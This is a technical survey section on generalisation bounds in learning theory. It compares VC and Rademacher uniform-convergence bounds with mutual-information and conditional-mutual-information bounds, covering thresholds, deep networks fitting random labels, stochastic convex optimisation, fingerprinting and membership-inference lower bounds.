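A uniform-convergence bound limits the largest generalisation gap over a whole class of hypotheses, whatever the algorithm. Its size depends on the richness of the class, which is usually measured by VC dimension or Rademacher complexity.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The **VC dimension** of a class of two-label classifiers is the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in all 2^d ways. Thresholds on the line, which label an input 1 when it is at least t, have VC dimension 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of dimension d can label n ≥ d inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways. For d = 10 and n = 100, this bound is about 2 × 10¹⁴, while the number of possible labellings is 2^100, or about 10³⁰.

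**Rademacher complexity** measures how well a class can fit random signs. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let σ_1, …, σ_n be independent fair signs. For inputs X_1, …, X_n,

R̂_n = E sup_w (1/n) Σ σ_i w(X_i),

where the average is over the signs. For a class that contains only the two constant classifiers, R̂_n is 0.08 with 100 inputs. For lookup tables it is 1, because some table matches any signs exactly.

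For 0–1 loss, these quantities bound the largest gap:

E sup_w [L_μ(w) − L_S(w)] ≤ E R̂_n ≤ √(2d log(en/d)/n).

The proof of the left-hand inequality replaces L_μ with the average loss on a second, independent sample. Swapping an example with its partner in the second sample doesn't change the joint distribution, so one can multiply each difference in loss by a random sign. Steinke and Zakynthinou modelled the supersample on this step. The right-hand inequality follows from the Sauer–Shelah lemma and a limit on the largest of finitely many sub-Gaussian averages. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.045. Chaining removes the logarithm and gives a bound of order √(d/n).

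VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, and Rademacher complexity depends on the class and the inputs. I(S;W) also depends on the algorithm and the data distribution μ, so it can be small even if the class is rich.

For a finite class of k hypotheses, the two approaches are nearly the same. For losses between 0 and 1, the union bound limits the average largest gap to √(log k/(2n)). The information bound replaces log k with the entropy of the output, which is at most log k.

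### A two-stage algorithm for VC classes

An infinite class puts no limit on the entropy, but it can label a finite set of inputs in only finitely many ways. Xu and Raginsky use this to analyse a known algorithm for a class of VC dimension V:

1. Split the sample into S_1, with n_1 examples, and S_2, with n_2 examples.
2. For each way in which the class can label the inputs in S_1, keep one hypothesis that produces that labelling.
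3. Return the kept hypothesis with the smallest average loss on S_2.

For thresholds and distinct inputs, step 2 keeps n_1 + 1 hypotheses, one for each position of the threshold relative to the inputs. In general it keeps at most (n_1 + 1)^V. Once S_1 is fixed, step 3 is a choice from a finite set using fresh data, so I(S_2;W|S_1) is at most V log(n_1 + 1). The information bound then gives

E L_μ(W) − E L_{S_2}(W) ≤ √(V log(n_1 + 1)/(2n_2)).

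For V = 10 and two halves of 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.033, and it applies only to the gap on the second half. The kept set may lack the best hypothesis in the class, but this adds at most a constant times √(V/n_1) to the expected risk. The excess risk is then of order √(V log n/n), as in the classical analysis without chaining.

The algorithm succeeds without making I(S;W) small. For example, if the kept thresholds are midpoints between inputs in S_1, the output is a continuous function of the sample and I(S;W) is infinite. The algorithm uses S_1 only to find where the inputs lie. Bassily and colleagues show that a learner that knows the input distribution can learn any class of VC dimension d with I(S;W) of order d log n.

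### Thresholds

Without that knowledge, I(S;W) cannot be kept bounded even for thresholds. Bassily and colleagues consider learners that are proper, meaning that they return a hypothesis from the class, and consistent, meaning that they make no training errors when some hypothesis in the class makes none. They prove that, with N possible inputs, for every such learner there is a data distribution under which I(S;W) is at least of order log log N / n².

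In their proof, they look for one training example with many possible partners that each change the output. The inputs are 1, …, N, with N = 2^k. They use samples made up of n − 2 copies of the point 1 with label 0, one point i with label 0, and one larger point j with label 1. A proper, consistent learner must return a threshold above i and no higher than j. They put these thresholds in an N × N table, with the same value at (i,j) and (j,i), and i at position (i,i).

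Some row of the table contains at least k + 1 different values. The proof is by induction on k. The table is symmetric, so rows and columns are interchangeable. Among the inputs in the lower half, all thresholds lie in the lower half, and by induction some row r has k different values there. Among the inputs in the upper half, some column c likewise has k different values, all in the upper half. If the entry where row r meets column c lies in the lower half, it is new to column c, and otherwise it is new to row r, so one of them has at least k + 1 different values.

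So some point r has at least k/2 partners on one side of it, each leading to a different threshold. We choose a data distribution that puts almost all its mass on the point 1, mass 1/(2(n − 2)) on r, and another 1/(2(n − 2)) spread evenly over the partners. With probability of order 1/n², the last two examples are r and one partner, and all the others are the point 1. The output then identifies the partner, which takes log(k/2) nats of information. For randomised learners, Bassily and colleagues replace distinct output values with output distributions that concentrate on disjoint sets.

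If the learner ignores the order of its examples, r and the partner can appear anywhere in the sample, so the factor 1/n² becomes a constant of about 0.09. For 64-bit inputs, k = 64 and the lower bound is only 0.3 nats. The mutual information is much larger for the learner that returns the smallest training input labelled 1, about 36 nats for 10,000 inputs spread uniformly over 2⁶⁴ values, but even then the bound on the gap is 0.043. The failure is therefore mild on a computer, although it is real for infinite domains.

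Bassily and colleagues left open whether an improper or inconsistent learner could do better. Livni and Moran (2020) show in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that it cannot. For any learner, sample size and number M, there is a data distribution μ, fitted perfectly by some threshold, such that for every prior Q, even one chosen with knowledge of μ, with probability at least 1/16 over samples, either D(P(W|S)‖Q) exceeds M or the expected risk exceeds 1/4. Setting Q = P_W gives a bound on mutual information. If the expected risk exceeds 1/4 with probability less than 1/32, the divergence exceeds M with probability at least 1/32, so I(S;W) is at least M/32.

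The proof uses Ramsey theory to find a large set of inputs on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples rather than their values. Inputs are drawn uniformly from this set, with the true threshold in the middle. An accurate learner must mostly predict 0 at the bottom of the set and 1 at the top, so its probability of predicting 1 must jump at some training example. Moving that example moves the jump, so the output carries information about the example's position. With enough possible positions, no single prior can be close to all the resulting output distributions.

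The data distribution must be chosen after the learner. If the distribution is fixed in advance, a few well-placed thresholds approximate all the others, and a uniform prior on them gives a good bound. Livni and Moran regard the mild dependence on domain size as the main caveat. Their theorem shows only that the sample size must grow as log* N, the number of times one must take logarithms before N falls to 1 or below. For N = 2^65,536, log* N is 5.

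The obstacle also applies to larger classes, such as linear classifiers and neural networks, because they contain copies of the threshold problem. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) uses Livni and Moran's theorem to show that a class must have finite Littlestone dimension if some learner for it always keeps its output distribution close in KL divergence to a prior. The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force when a learner predicts labels one at a time, and it is infinite for thresholds on an infinite domain.

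### Conditional mutual information of VC classes

Conditioning on the supersample removes the dependence on the domain. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that every class of VC dimension d has an empirical risk minimiser with

CMI ≤ d log n + 2.

The proof relies on the algorithm breaking ties by a fixed order on the hypotheses, so that it returns the earliest one with the smallest training error. With the 2n candidate examples fixed, let h be the output for some outcome of the coins. No earlier hypothesis can agree with h on all 2n inputs, because it would have the same training error as h and the algorithm would have returned it. The labels that h gives to the candidates therefore determine h. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most e²n^d such labellings, so the entropy of the output is at most d log n + 2 nats.

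For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the square-root CMI bound is 0.048, close to the 0.045 from Rademacher complexity. If the training error is always zero, the bound CMI/(n log 2) is 0.0017.

Tie-breaking matters because VC dimension limits only the labellings a class can produce. Many thresholds lie between the largest training input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, and an algorithm could choose one whose low-order digits encode the whole training set. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that the conditional mutual information (CMI) of such an algorithm would be almost n log 2, the maximum, although uniform convergence still guarantees a small gap. Evaluated CMI uses only the losses, so it does not measure the information in these digits. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CMI framework gives a useful,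 if not optimal, bound for any algorithm whose outputs lie in a class of finite VC dimension.

The factor log n is not always necessary, since the earlier threshold learner has bounded CMI. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that every VC class has a learner with CMI of order d, but this is false for proper learners. In *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) give classes for which no function of d alone bounds the CMI of any proper learner. Proper learning of these classes to accuracy ε needs at least about (1/ε) log(1/ε) examples, but a CMI of order d would imply that fewer are enough.

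*The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, October 2026) gives an improper learner whose evaluated CMI is of order d when some hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly. The learner shuffles the sample, divides it into five parts, trains a base learner on each and takes a majority vote. To see why voting helps, suppose a single base learner errs on each of the 2n candidates with probability d/n. The entropies of these errors add up to more than 2d log(n/d), so the logarithmic factor remains. When the vote is wrong, at least three base learners are wrong, including at least two of the four that did not train on the candidate's pair. The error probability is therefore roughly squared, and the sum of the entropies stays of order d.

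The constant is too large for the theorem to be useful in practice. With a base learner whose expected error on m examples is d/m, the theorem gives 9,600d bits, which improves on d log n only for samples of more than 2^9,600 examples. No one yet knows whether some improper learner achieves order d for CMI itself.

### Networks that can fit random labels

The class-wide bounds fail for large neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. The table gives the difference between training and test accuracy for the networks trained without explicit regularisation.

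| Network | Parameters | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the inputs has the same value for true and random labels. It must therefore be at least 0.90 for the Inception network, even though the gap with true labels is 0.14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is close to 1. Uniform stability has the same problem, because it must hold for every possible labelling.

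Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the network could still fit random labels with the penalty switched on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that the algorithm generalises well without a simple model class.

Mutual information can differ between true and random labels, because changing the labels changes μ. A network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes carries at least 50,000 log 10 ≈ 115,000 nats about its sample. The bound is then at least 1.07, which is vacuous but not far above the true gap of 0.90. With true labels, the images largely determine the labels, so fitting them may require less information.

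### Restricting the class to the algorithm's outputs

A natural fix is to apply uniform convergence only to hypotheses that the algorithm returns on data from μ. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define the tightest bound of this kind. They choose a set 𝒮 of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ and keep only the hypotheses that the algorithm returns on samples in 𝒮. The bound is the largest absolute generalisation gap of any kept hypothesis on any sample in 𝒮, with 𝒮 chosen to minimise this value.

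They then construct a linear classifier for which even this bound is nearly vacuous. Each input has a signal part x_1 and a noise part x_2. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x_1 = 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n. The noise x_2 has D independent normal coordinates, each with variance 32/D. One pass of gradient descent from zero, with step size 1, gives the weights

w_1 = 2nu and w_2 = Σ y_i x_{2,i}.

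The classifier is correct when y(w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2) is positive. The signal always contributes 4 to this score. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the noise contributes the following:

- On a fresh example, the noise term is random with mean zero and standard deviation about 1, so the error rate is about 0.00004.
- On a training example, w_2 contains the example's own noise, which adds about 32.
- On a training example with the sign of x_2 reversed, the noise subtracts about 32, so the score is about −28 and the classifier is wrong.

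Flipping the sign of the noise in every example of the training sample S gives a sample S′ on which the classifier learned from S misclassifies every example. Since normal noise is symmetric, S′ has the same distribution as S. For δ ≤ 1/4, each sample falls outside 𝒮 with probability at most 1/4, so both are in 𝒮 with probability at least 1/2. The bound must then hold on S′ for the classifier learned from S, whose error on S′ is 1 and whose expected risk is almost 0.

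Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The data were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had 100,000 hidden units. As the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified every one. In a separate experiment on MNIST with a batch size of 1, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), while published bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

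A bound based on the dependence between sample and output does not automatically avoid the problem. In the linear example, w_2 has a large inner product with the noise of each training example and a small one with that of each held-out example. Almost every coin can therefore be inferred from w_2, so the CMI computed from the parameters is close to its maximum and the square-root bound is vacuous. CMI gives a useful bound here only if it is computed from the losses instead. Nearly all the losses are zero, so each loss difference contains at most 0.0005 nats of information about its coin, which gives a bound of 0.03.

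The negative result concerns two-sided bounds, and the training error on S′ overestimates the expected risk. A one-sided bound on the kept hypotheses would be small because their expected risk is small, but proving that their risk is small was the original aim. Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided, and show that PAC-Bayesian bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. They do not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that the result is compatible with classical theory, in which uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class under every data distribution, but not for explaining one algorithm on one distribution.

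Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the learned hypothesis W with a surrogate W̃ from a simpler class and write the gap as

[L_μ(W) − L_μ(W̃)] + [L_μ(W̃) − L_S(W̃)] + [L_S(W̃) − L_S(W)].

Uniform convergence over the surrogates bounds the middle bracket, but the other two brackets need separate arguments. In the linear example above, one could take the surrogate with w_2 = 0, which never errs. One would then still have to show that the noise in w_2 rarely changes a prediction on new data.

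Their main application is linear regression with more features than examples, where the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly can still predict well. They prove that no class containing this predictor with probability above 2/3 has a tight uniform bound. Their surrogate is the predictor that the same algorithm would learn if the labels had no noise. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates and gives essentially the same risk bound as an earlier direct analysis. The method is therefore consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's conclusion about the learned predictor itself, and works only if someone can find a suitable surrogate.

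CMI bounds can hold even when the hypothesis class is not simple. "Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization" (2021) proves that, if a perfect hypothesis exists, CMI can express leave-one-out arguments, which bound the error on an example omitted from training, even when the possible outputs have infinite VC dimension.

### What each bound needs

| Bound | What it needs | What it ignores | Can it be computed from data? |
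|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | The VC dimension of the class | The algorithm and μ | Yes, if the dimension is known |
| Rademacher complexity | The inputs and the class's best fit to random signs | The algorithm and the true labels | In principle, but finding the best fit is hard for networks |
| Mutual information, I(S;W) | The joint law of sample and output | Whether the information affects the loss | No, except through upper limits such as entropy or privacy |
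| PAC-Bayesian | A prior fixed before training and the output law | Distances between hypotheses | Yes, if the divergence has a formula |
| CMI of the parameters | The output's dependence on the coins | Information about the candidates themselves | Usually only through upper limits, such as d log n + 2 |
| Evaluated CMI | Losses on training and held-out examples | Anything in the output that does not change these losses | It can be estimated, with held-out data and repeated training |
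| Wasserstein distance | A Lipschitz loss and the output laws | The averaging of independent losses | Rarely, though retraining with one example replaced gives an estimated upper limit |

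## Learning problems on which the information bounds fail

For classifiers of finite VC dimension, CMI gives guarantees close to the classical ones. It does much worse in stochastic convex optimisation, where a hypothesis is a vector w in d dimensions and the loss ℓ(w,z) is a convex function of w for every example z. The goal is a small excess risk, which is the risk of the learned vector minus that of the best allowed vector. The loss is L-Lipschitz in w and, unless stated otherwise, the allowed vectors are those of length at most 1.

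Good algorithms for these problems reach an excess risk of ε with about 1/ε² examples, whatever the dimension d. One of them is the penalised algorithm from the section on Wasserstein distance, which minimises L_S(w) + (λ/2)|w|². Its expected gap is at most 2L²/(λn), and the penalty raises the training loss by at most λ/2, so its excess risk is at most λ/2 + 2L²/(λn). Setting λ = 2L/√n makes this bound 2L/√n. If L = 1, then 400 examples are enough for an excess risk of 0.1.

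Other algorithms can fail on the same problems. Suppose each example z is a list of d independent fair bits, and the loss of a vector w is Σ z(j)w(j)². With n = 20 and d ≈ 629 million, about 600 coordinates are 0 in all 20 training examples. A vector of length 1 along any of these coordinates has a training loss of 0 and an expected loss of 1/2. An algorithm that minimises the training loss could return it, so no uniform bound over all allowed vectors can be below 1/2. The zero vector also has a training loss of 0, but its expected loss is 0. Success therefore depends on the algorithm, so bounds that take the algorithm into account ought to do better here than uniform bounds.

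### Gradient descent can list its blind spots

In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) add to this loss a very small multiple of Σ z(j)w(j) and the largest coordinate of w (or 0 if all coordinates are negative). Gradient descent starts at zero and takes 2n² steps of size 1/(n√(5n)), or 800 steps of size 0.005 when n = 20.

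A coordinate is bad if it is 0 in every training example. Only the last term affects training on the bad coordinates, and it moves them one at a time from 0 to −0.005. The quadratic term keeps all other coordinates very close to 0, so the output shows which coordinates are bad.

This list gives away the coins in the supersample. The training member of each pair is 0 in all of the roughly 600 bad coordinates, while the held-out member has fresh random bits there and is 0 in all of them with probability only about 2^(−600). CMI is therefore almost n log 2, its maximum. For L-Lipschitz losses on vectors of length at most R, Haghifam and colleagues prove the bound

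expected gap ≤ LR √(8 CMI/n).

Here L = 4 and R = 1, so the bound is about 9.4 however large n is. The mutual information I(S;W) is of order n³, because there are about n² bad coordinates and identifying each takes order n nats. The true gap is at most of order 1/√n. For n = 20 it is about 0.0075, because the output has length only 0.12.

Adding normal noise to the output, a common remedy, doesn't help. To hide the list, the noise would need a standard deviation comparable to 0.005 in each coordinate. Over 629 million coordinates, that gives a total length of about 125, which makes the hypothesis useless. Noise with a total length of 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.000004 per coordinate, which is too small to hide the list. Haghifam and colleagues prove that, for every noise level, either the information term or the change in the loss stays above a constant, even if someone who knows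 μ chooses the level. They extend this result to PAC-Bayesian bounds and use other examples to show that bounds based on single-sample information and evaluated CMI also fail.

All this concerns one algorithm, in a dimension that grows exponentially with n. Some other algorithm might learn equally well with less information.

### Fingerprinting

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) rules this out for mutual information. The loss of hypothesis w on example z is |w − z|², and every coordinate of an example is +1/√d or −1/√d, so every example has length 1. The coordinates are independent, and coordinate j has mean p_j/√d for an unknown bias p_j. The best hypothesis is the mean vector EZ, and any other w has excess risk |w − EZ|², so learning amounts to estimating the d biases.

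The proof uses fingerprinting, a technique from research on privacy which shows that an accurate estimate must be correlated with the data behind it. Take one coordinate and rescale it, so that the examples are signs Z_1, …, Z_n with mean p. Let f be the learner's estimate of p, and let g(p) be its average over samples. Differentiating the probabilities of the signs with respect to p gives

g′(p) = E[f · Σ(Z_i − p)]/(1 − p²).

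If the estimate is accurate for every p, then g(p) is close to p and its slope is about 1 on average. The covariances between f and the n signs must then add up to about 1 − p². If the estimate ignored the sample, the slope of g would be zero.

To make this precise, draw p uniformly between −1/3 and 1/3. Integration by parts gives E[(1/9 − p²)g′(p)] = 2E[pf]. Adding the mean squared error, E(f − p)² = E f² − 2E[pf] + E p², cancels the terms in pf and leaves

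E[(1/9 − p²)g′(p)] + E(f − p)² = E f² + 1/27.

So if the mean squared error is below 1/54, the first term, a weighted average of the total covariance, must be above 1/54. This holds for any estimator and any sample size.

Livni then converts covariance into information. If X lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero, and E Y² ≤ 1, then I(X;Y) is at least (E XY)⁴/8. Applying this to every coordinate and every example, and adding up the results, shows that for any learner that reaches an excess risk of ε < 1/54 with n examples, there is a data distribution for which

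I(S;W) ≥ Σ I(W;Z_i) ≥ constant × d/(ε⁵n⁶),

up to logarithmic factors. The constant in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so the result matters for how the information grows with d rather than for actual values. The distribution has to depend on the learner. If it were fixed in advance, a learner that always returned EZ would have no excess risk and no information about its sample.

For algorithms whose excess risk shrinks as 1/√n, the lower limit is of order d/n^3.5. Adding noise does not avoid this limit, because the theorem covers every learner that remains accurate. Choosing from a fine grid of vectors, as in the earlier rounding argument, keeps the information to order d log n, but the resulting bound, of order √(d/n), is no better than a standard uniform bound for Lipschitz losses. Unlike the threshold problem, this problem never requires the information to be infinite.

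### The sample mean on Livni's instance

The average of the n examples is a natural learner for this problem. Its excess risk is at most 1/n, and its expected gap is

2E⟨W, W − EZ⟩ = 2(1 − |EZ|²)/n,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The gap is therefore at most 2/n, and exactly 2/n when all the signs are fair.

For this learner, the single-sample Wasserstein bound is at most 8/n in any dimension. Two examples are at most 2 apart, so replacing one moves the average by at most 2/n. The loss |w − z|² is 4-Lipschitz because its gradient has length 2|w − z| ≤ 4. The coupling argument based on replacing one example then gives the bound 4 · 2/n.

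Livni points out, using Rademacher complexity, that uniform convergence also bounds the gap in this problem. The gap of a fixed w is 2⟨w, Z̄ − EZ⟩, where Z̄ is the sample average. The largest gap over all allowed vectors is therefore 2|Z̄ − EZ|, which is at most 2/√n on average.

The information bound grows with d. When the signs are fair and n = 100, each coordinate of the average carries 0.005 nats about the same coordinate of a given example, so I(W;Z_i) is 0.005d. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so σ = 2 and the single-sample bound is 0.2√d.

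| Bound for n = 100 | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Single-sample Wasserstein | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Uniform convergence | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Single-sample information, σ = 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Single-sample information, σ = 2/√d | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last row uses a much smaller σ. For a fixed w, the only random part of the loss is −2⟨w,Z⟩, a sum of d independent terms. By Hoeffding's lemma, it is sub-Gaussian with parameter 2|w|/√d, so σ = 2/√d is enough. The factor 1/d in σ² then cancels the factor d in the information. Livni's argument that the bound is vacuous uses the range of the loss, which is necessary if nothing is known about μ. For these distributions, knowing that the coordinates are independent makes it possible to avoid the dependence on dimension, although the lower limit on I(S;W) still holds.

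### Tracing the training examples

A large I(S;W) need not mean that the learner has stored many examples. A single example has up to d log 2 nats of entropy, so storing just one could account for the mutual information in Livni's result. CMI distinguishes storing one example from storing many, because each example can contribute at most log 2 nats. Livni asked whether a learner with the optimal rate could keep its CMI below order √n.

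Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it can't. Their examples are the same vectors of signs, but the loss is −⟨w,z⟩. They consider every learner that, whatever the data distribution, has an excess risk of at most ε with high probability. If d is at least of order n² log n, each such learner has a CMI at least of order 1/ε² on some distribution.

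The proof gives each member of a pair a score, a weighted inner product between the output and that member's deviation from the mean. In high dimensions the held-out member's score is almost zero. A version of the fingerprinting argument shows that the training members' scores add up to at least order ε. Their squares add up to at most order ε⁴, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality at least order 1/ε² of the scores must be clearly above zero, and each of these reveals the coin that decided which member of its pair was used for training.

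The limit is tight because, when n is larger than necessary, a learner can train on only about 1/ε² randomly chosen examples, which gives it a CMI of order 1/ε². The smallest sufficient sample size is also of order 1/ε². At that size, CMI is proportional to n, so the CMI bound stays above a constant. The bound guarantees a gap of order ε only when n is at least of order 1/ε⁴.

Measuring the information one coin at a time gives the same lower bound. Adding a quadratic penalty ½|w|² to the loss reduces the number of examples needed to order 1/ε, but CMI is still of order 1/ε. A fixed-size sample compression scheme is a learner whose output can be reconstructed from a fixed number of its training examples. The CMI of such a learner grows only as log n, so the results also rule out these schemes.

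Attias and colleagues also show that membership inference succeeds against accurate learners. The adversary is given the learner's output, the data distribution and one example, and must decide whether the example was in the training set. It must almost never mistake a fresh example for a training example. For every accurate learner that uses close to the minimum number of examples, there is a data distribution under which the adversary identifies a constant fraction of the training set.

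For example, suppose the output is the sample mean, with n = 100, d = 10,000 and fair signs. Its inner product with a fresh example has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001. Its inner product with a training example has almost the same standard deviation but mean 0.01, because the average contains 1/100 of that example. An adversary who guesses that an example was in the training set whenever the inner product is above 0.005 identifies nearly all the training examples, and the probability of wrongly including any of 100 fresh ones is about 0.00003.

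In *On Traceability in ℓ_p Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych and colleagues (2025) extend tracing to learners that are accurate only on average and to other ways of measuring distance. In some of these settings, the hard examples are sparse (most of their coordinates are zero) and the usual fingerprinting lemma does not apply, so they prove a new lemma for sparse examples. Their tracer identifies order n training examples for every learner whose expected excess risk is of order 1/√n. It requires a dimension of only order n log(1/ξ), where ξ is the allowed probability of accusing a fresh example.

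### Information in the loss differences

These results concern the information in the parameters. The losses can contain much less, as they did for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, so a lower bound on the information in the parameters does not imply one for the losses.

*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) proves a lower bound on the information that the loss differences themselves reveal about the coins. The results cover losses that depend on the example only through ⟨w,z⟩, including logistic loss, with or without certain penalties on the length of w. The learner must return an allowed vector, have an expected excess risk of at most ε on all the product distributions of signs, and use a sample size of the smallest order that suffices. If d is at least a constant multiple of n, the loss differences reveal order n bits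 about the coins for some distribution. Yueksel checked the main results in the proof language Lean.

The result can be explained by comparing the sum of the loss differences with the sum of their squares. Each difference is the held-out loss minus the training loss, so the differences add up to n times the gap. A fingerprinting argument shows that this sum is at least of order nε, on average over a suitable choice of distributions. Because the learner is accurate, the squares add up to at most order nε². The average signed difference is therefore comparable to the typical size of the differences, so the sign of a difference is evidence about its coin.

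In the sample mean example, with loss ½|w|² − ⟨w,z⟩, n = 100 and d = 10,000, each loss difference is about +0.01 or −0.01, depending on the coin, plus random noise with standard deviation 0.0014. The 100 loss differences therefore give almost 100 bits of information about the coins.

An observer who sees the losses only approximately learns less. If the observations contain normal noise with standard deviation τ, the information in the worst case is of order

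n/(1 + (τ/ε)²) bits.

In the example, where ε is 0.005, noise of 0.01 leaves about half a bit per pair, and noise of 0.1 leaves about 0.007 bits. The amount of information in the parameters doesn't determine how quickly noise removes the information from the losses. Yueksel constructs two learners whose outputs can be computed from each other, so their parameters contain the same information. With a million examples and τ = 0.0001, the first learner's loss differences reveal at most 300 bits under any of the distributions, while the second learner's reveal at least 125,000 bits under one of them.

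The loss-difference bound from the section on CMI therefore stays above a constant for some distribution, although the gap of every learner in this class is at most of order 1/√n. The bound multiplies the information term by the range of the losses, which is of order 1, while the loss differences are typically of order ε. Replacing the range with the root-mean-square size of the loss differences gives a bound of the right order on average over the distributions. But Yueksel notes that this root-mean-square size bounds the gap without any information term.

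### Replacing the range with stability

Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, also attribute the failure to the range. The factor LR in the bound for Lipschitz losses does not shrink as n grows, so they replace it with a measure of how much the loss changes when one training example changes.

One of their constructions reverses the supersample:

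1. Train on two samples that differ only in example i, which gives two outputs.
2. Toss a fair coin to decide which of the two versions of example i to reveal.
3. Measure what the revealed example tells an observer about the coin, if the observer already knows both outputs. Call this information J_i. It is at most log 2.

On the revealed example, subtract the loss of the output trained with it from the loss of the output trained without it. The average of this difference over i is the expected gap. If the algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β, the difference always lies between −β and β, and the Donsker–Varadhan argument gives

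|expected gap| ≤ (β/n) Σ √(2J_i) ≤ 1.18β.

For gradient descent in the example of Haghifam and colleagues, β is of order 1/√n, so the bound now shrinks at the right rate. But uniform stability alone gives a bound of β, and the information term improves on this only if J_i is below half a nat. Wang and Mao also define weaker kinds of stability that average over training runs, and describe a problem where their bounds are tight up to a constant but uniform stability gives a poor rate.

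A simpler bound in the same paper, (√2β/n) Σ √I(W;Z_i), uses the ordinary single-sample information, but it is false in general. Suppose W is the average of 100 independent signs Z_i, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is −wz. Then β = 0.02 and I(W;Z_i) = 0.005, so the formula gives 0.002, but the true gap is E W² = 0.01. The proof fails because it redraws the second output from its distribution given W, which makes the redrawn output correlated with Z_i through W, while the actual second output comes from a sample without Z_i and is independent of Z_i.

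### Random projection and quantisation

Sefidgaran and colleagues leave the algorithm alone and apply the CMI bound to a compressed version of its output. They multiply the d-dimensional output by a random matrix to get k numbers, add noise to these or round them, and then use the same matrix to turn them back into a d-dimensional vector. For a loss of −L⟨w,z⟩ on vectors of length at most R, the resulting bound is

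expected gap ≤ 8LR/√n

for every algorithm, every dimension and every distribution of examples with length at most 1.

Even k = 1 is enough, and the information in a single noisy number doesn't grow with d. The compressed vector averages to the original, and the gap, L⟨w, Z̄ − EZ⟩, is linear in w, so compression can leave the average gap almost unchanged. The compressed vector may have a very large norm, but it points in a random direction, so its inner product with any given example stays moderate.

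Livni's squared-error loss differs from this one only by a constant factor and terms that cancel in the gap, so the repair covers it too. But uniform convergence already bounds the largest gap by LR|Z̄ − EZ|, which is at most LR/√n on average, one eighth of the repaired CMI bound. For losses with a quadratic penalty, the repaired bound is still of order 1/√n, although the true gap of a good learner is of order 1/n. For a broader class of losses that depend on the example through one inner product and need not be convex, the bound is of order n^(−1/4). Sefidgaran and colleagues expect that Rademacher complexity would give 1/√n there.

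### Is memorisation necessary?

Attias and colleagues conclude that accurate learners must memorise a large part of their training data. Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation, because every learner in the linear problem has a compressed substitute that no adversary can trace reliably. The two papers use the same tracing game but hold different things fixed.

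| | Attias and colleagues | Substitute from a random projection | Substitute from a projection chosen for μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Excess risk of at most ε | The gap, nearly | The expected risk, nearly |
| Data distribution | Learner accurate on all, traceable on at least one | Any | One given μ |
| Stays within the allowed vectors? | Yes, or the loss penalises leaving | No | Not guaranteed |

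A small gap is much easier to achieve than a small excess risk. When L = R = 1, the average gap of any learner in this problem is at most 1/√n, so even a learner that always returns the zero vector, and so memorises nothing, matches an accurate learner's gap to within 1/√n. The substitute can match it more closely, to within order n^(−r) for any chosen r, but this result concerns only the gap, not the excess risk.

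The substitute's accuracy depends on whether vectors longer than 1 are allowed. For the linear loss, its expected risk equals the original's on average, because the compressed vector averages to the original. But its squared length is roughly d/k times the original's, so with d = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, an output of length 1 becomes a vector of length about 32. A low linear risk at that length is little evidence of accuracy, because lengthening any useful vector lowers its risk. Shrinking the substitute back to length 1 removes about 97% of its advantage over the zero vector. With the loss |w − z|², the extra length adds about 1,000 to the risk.

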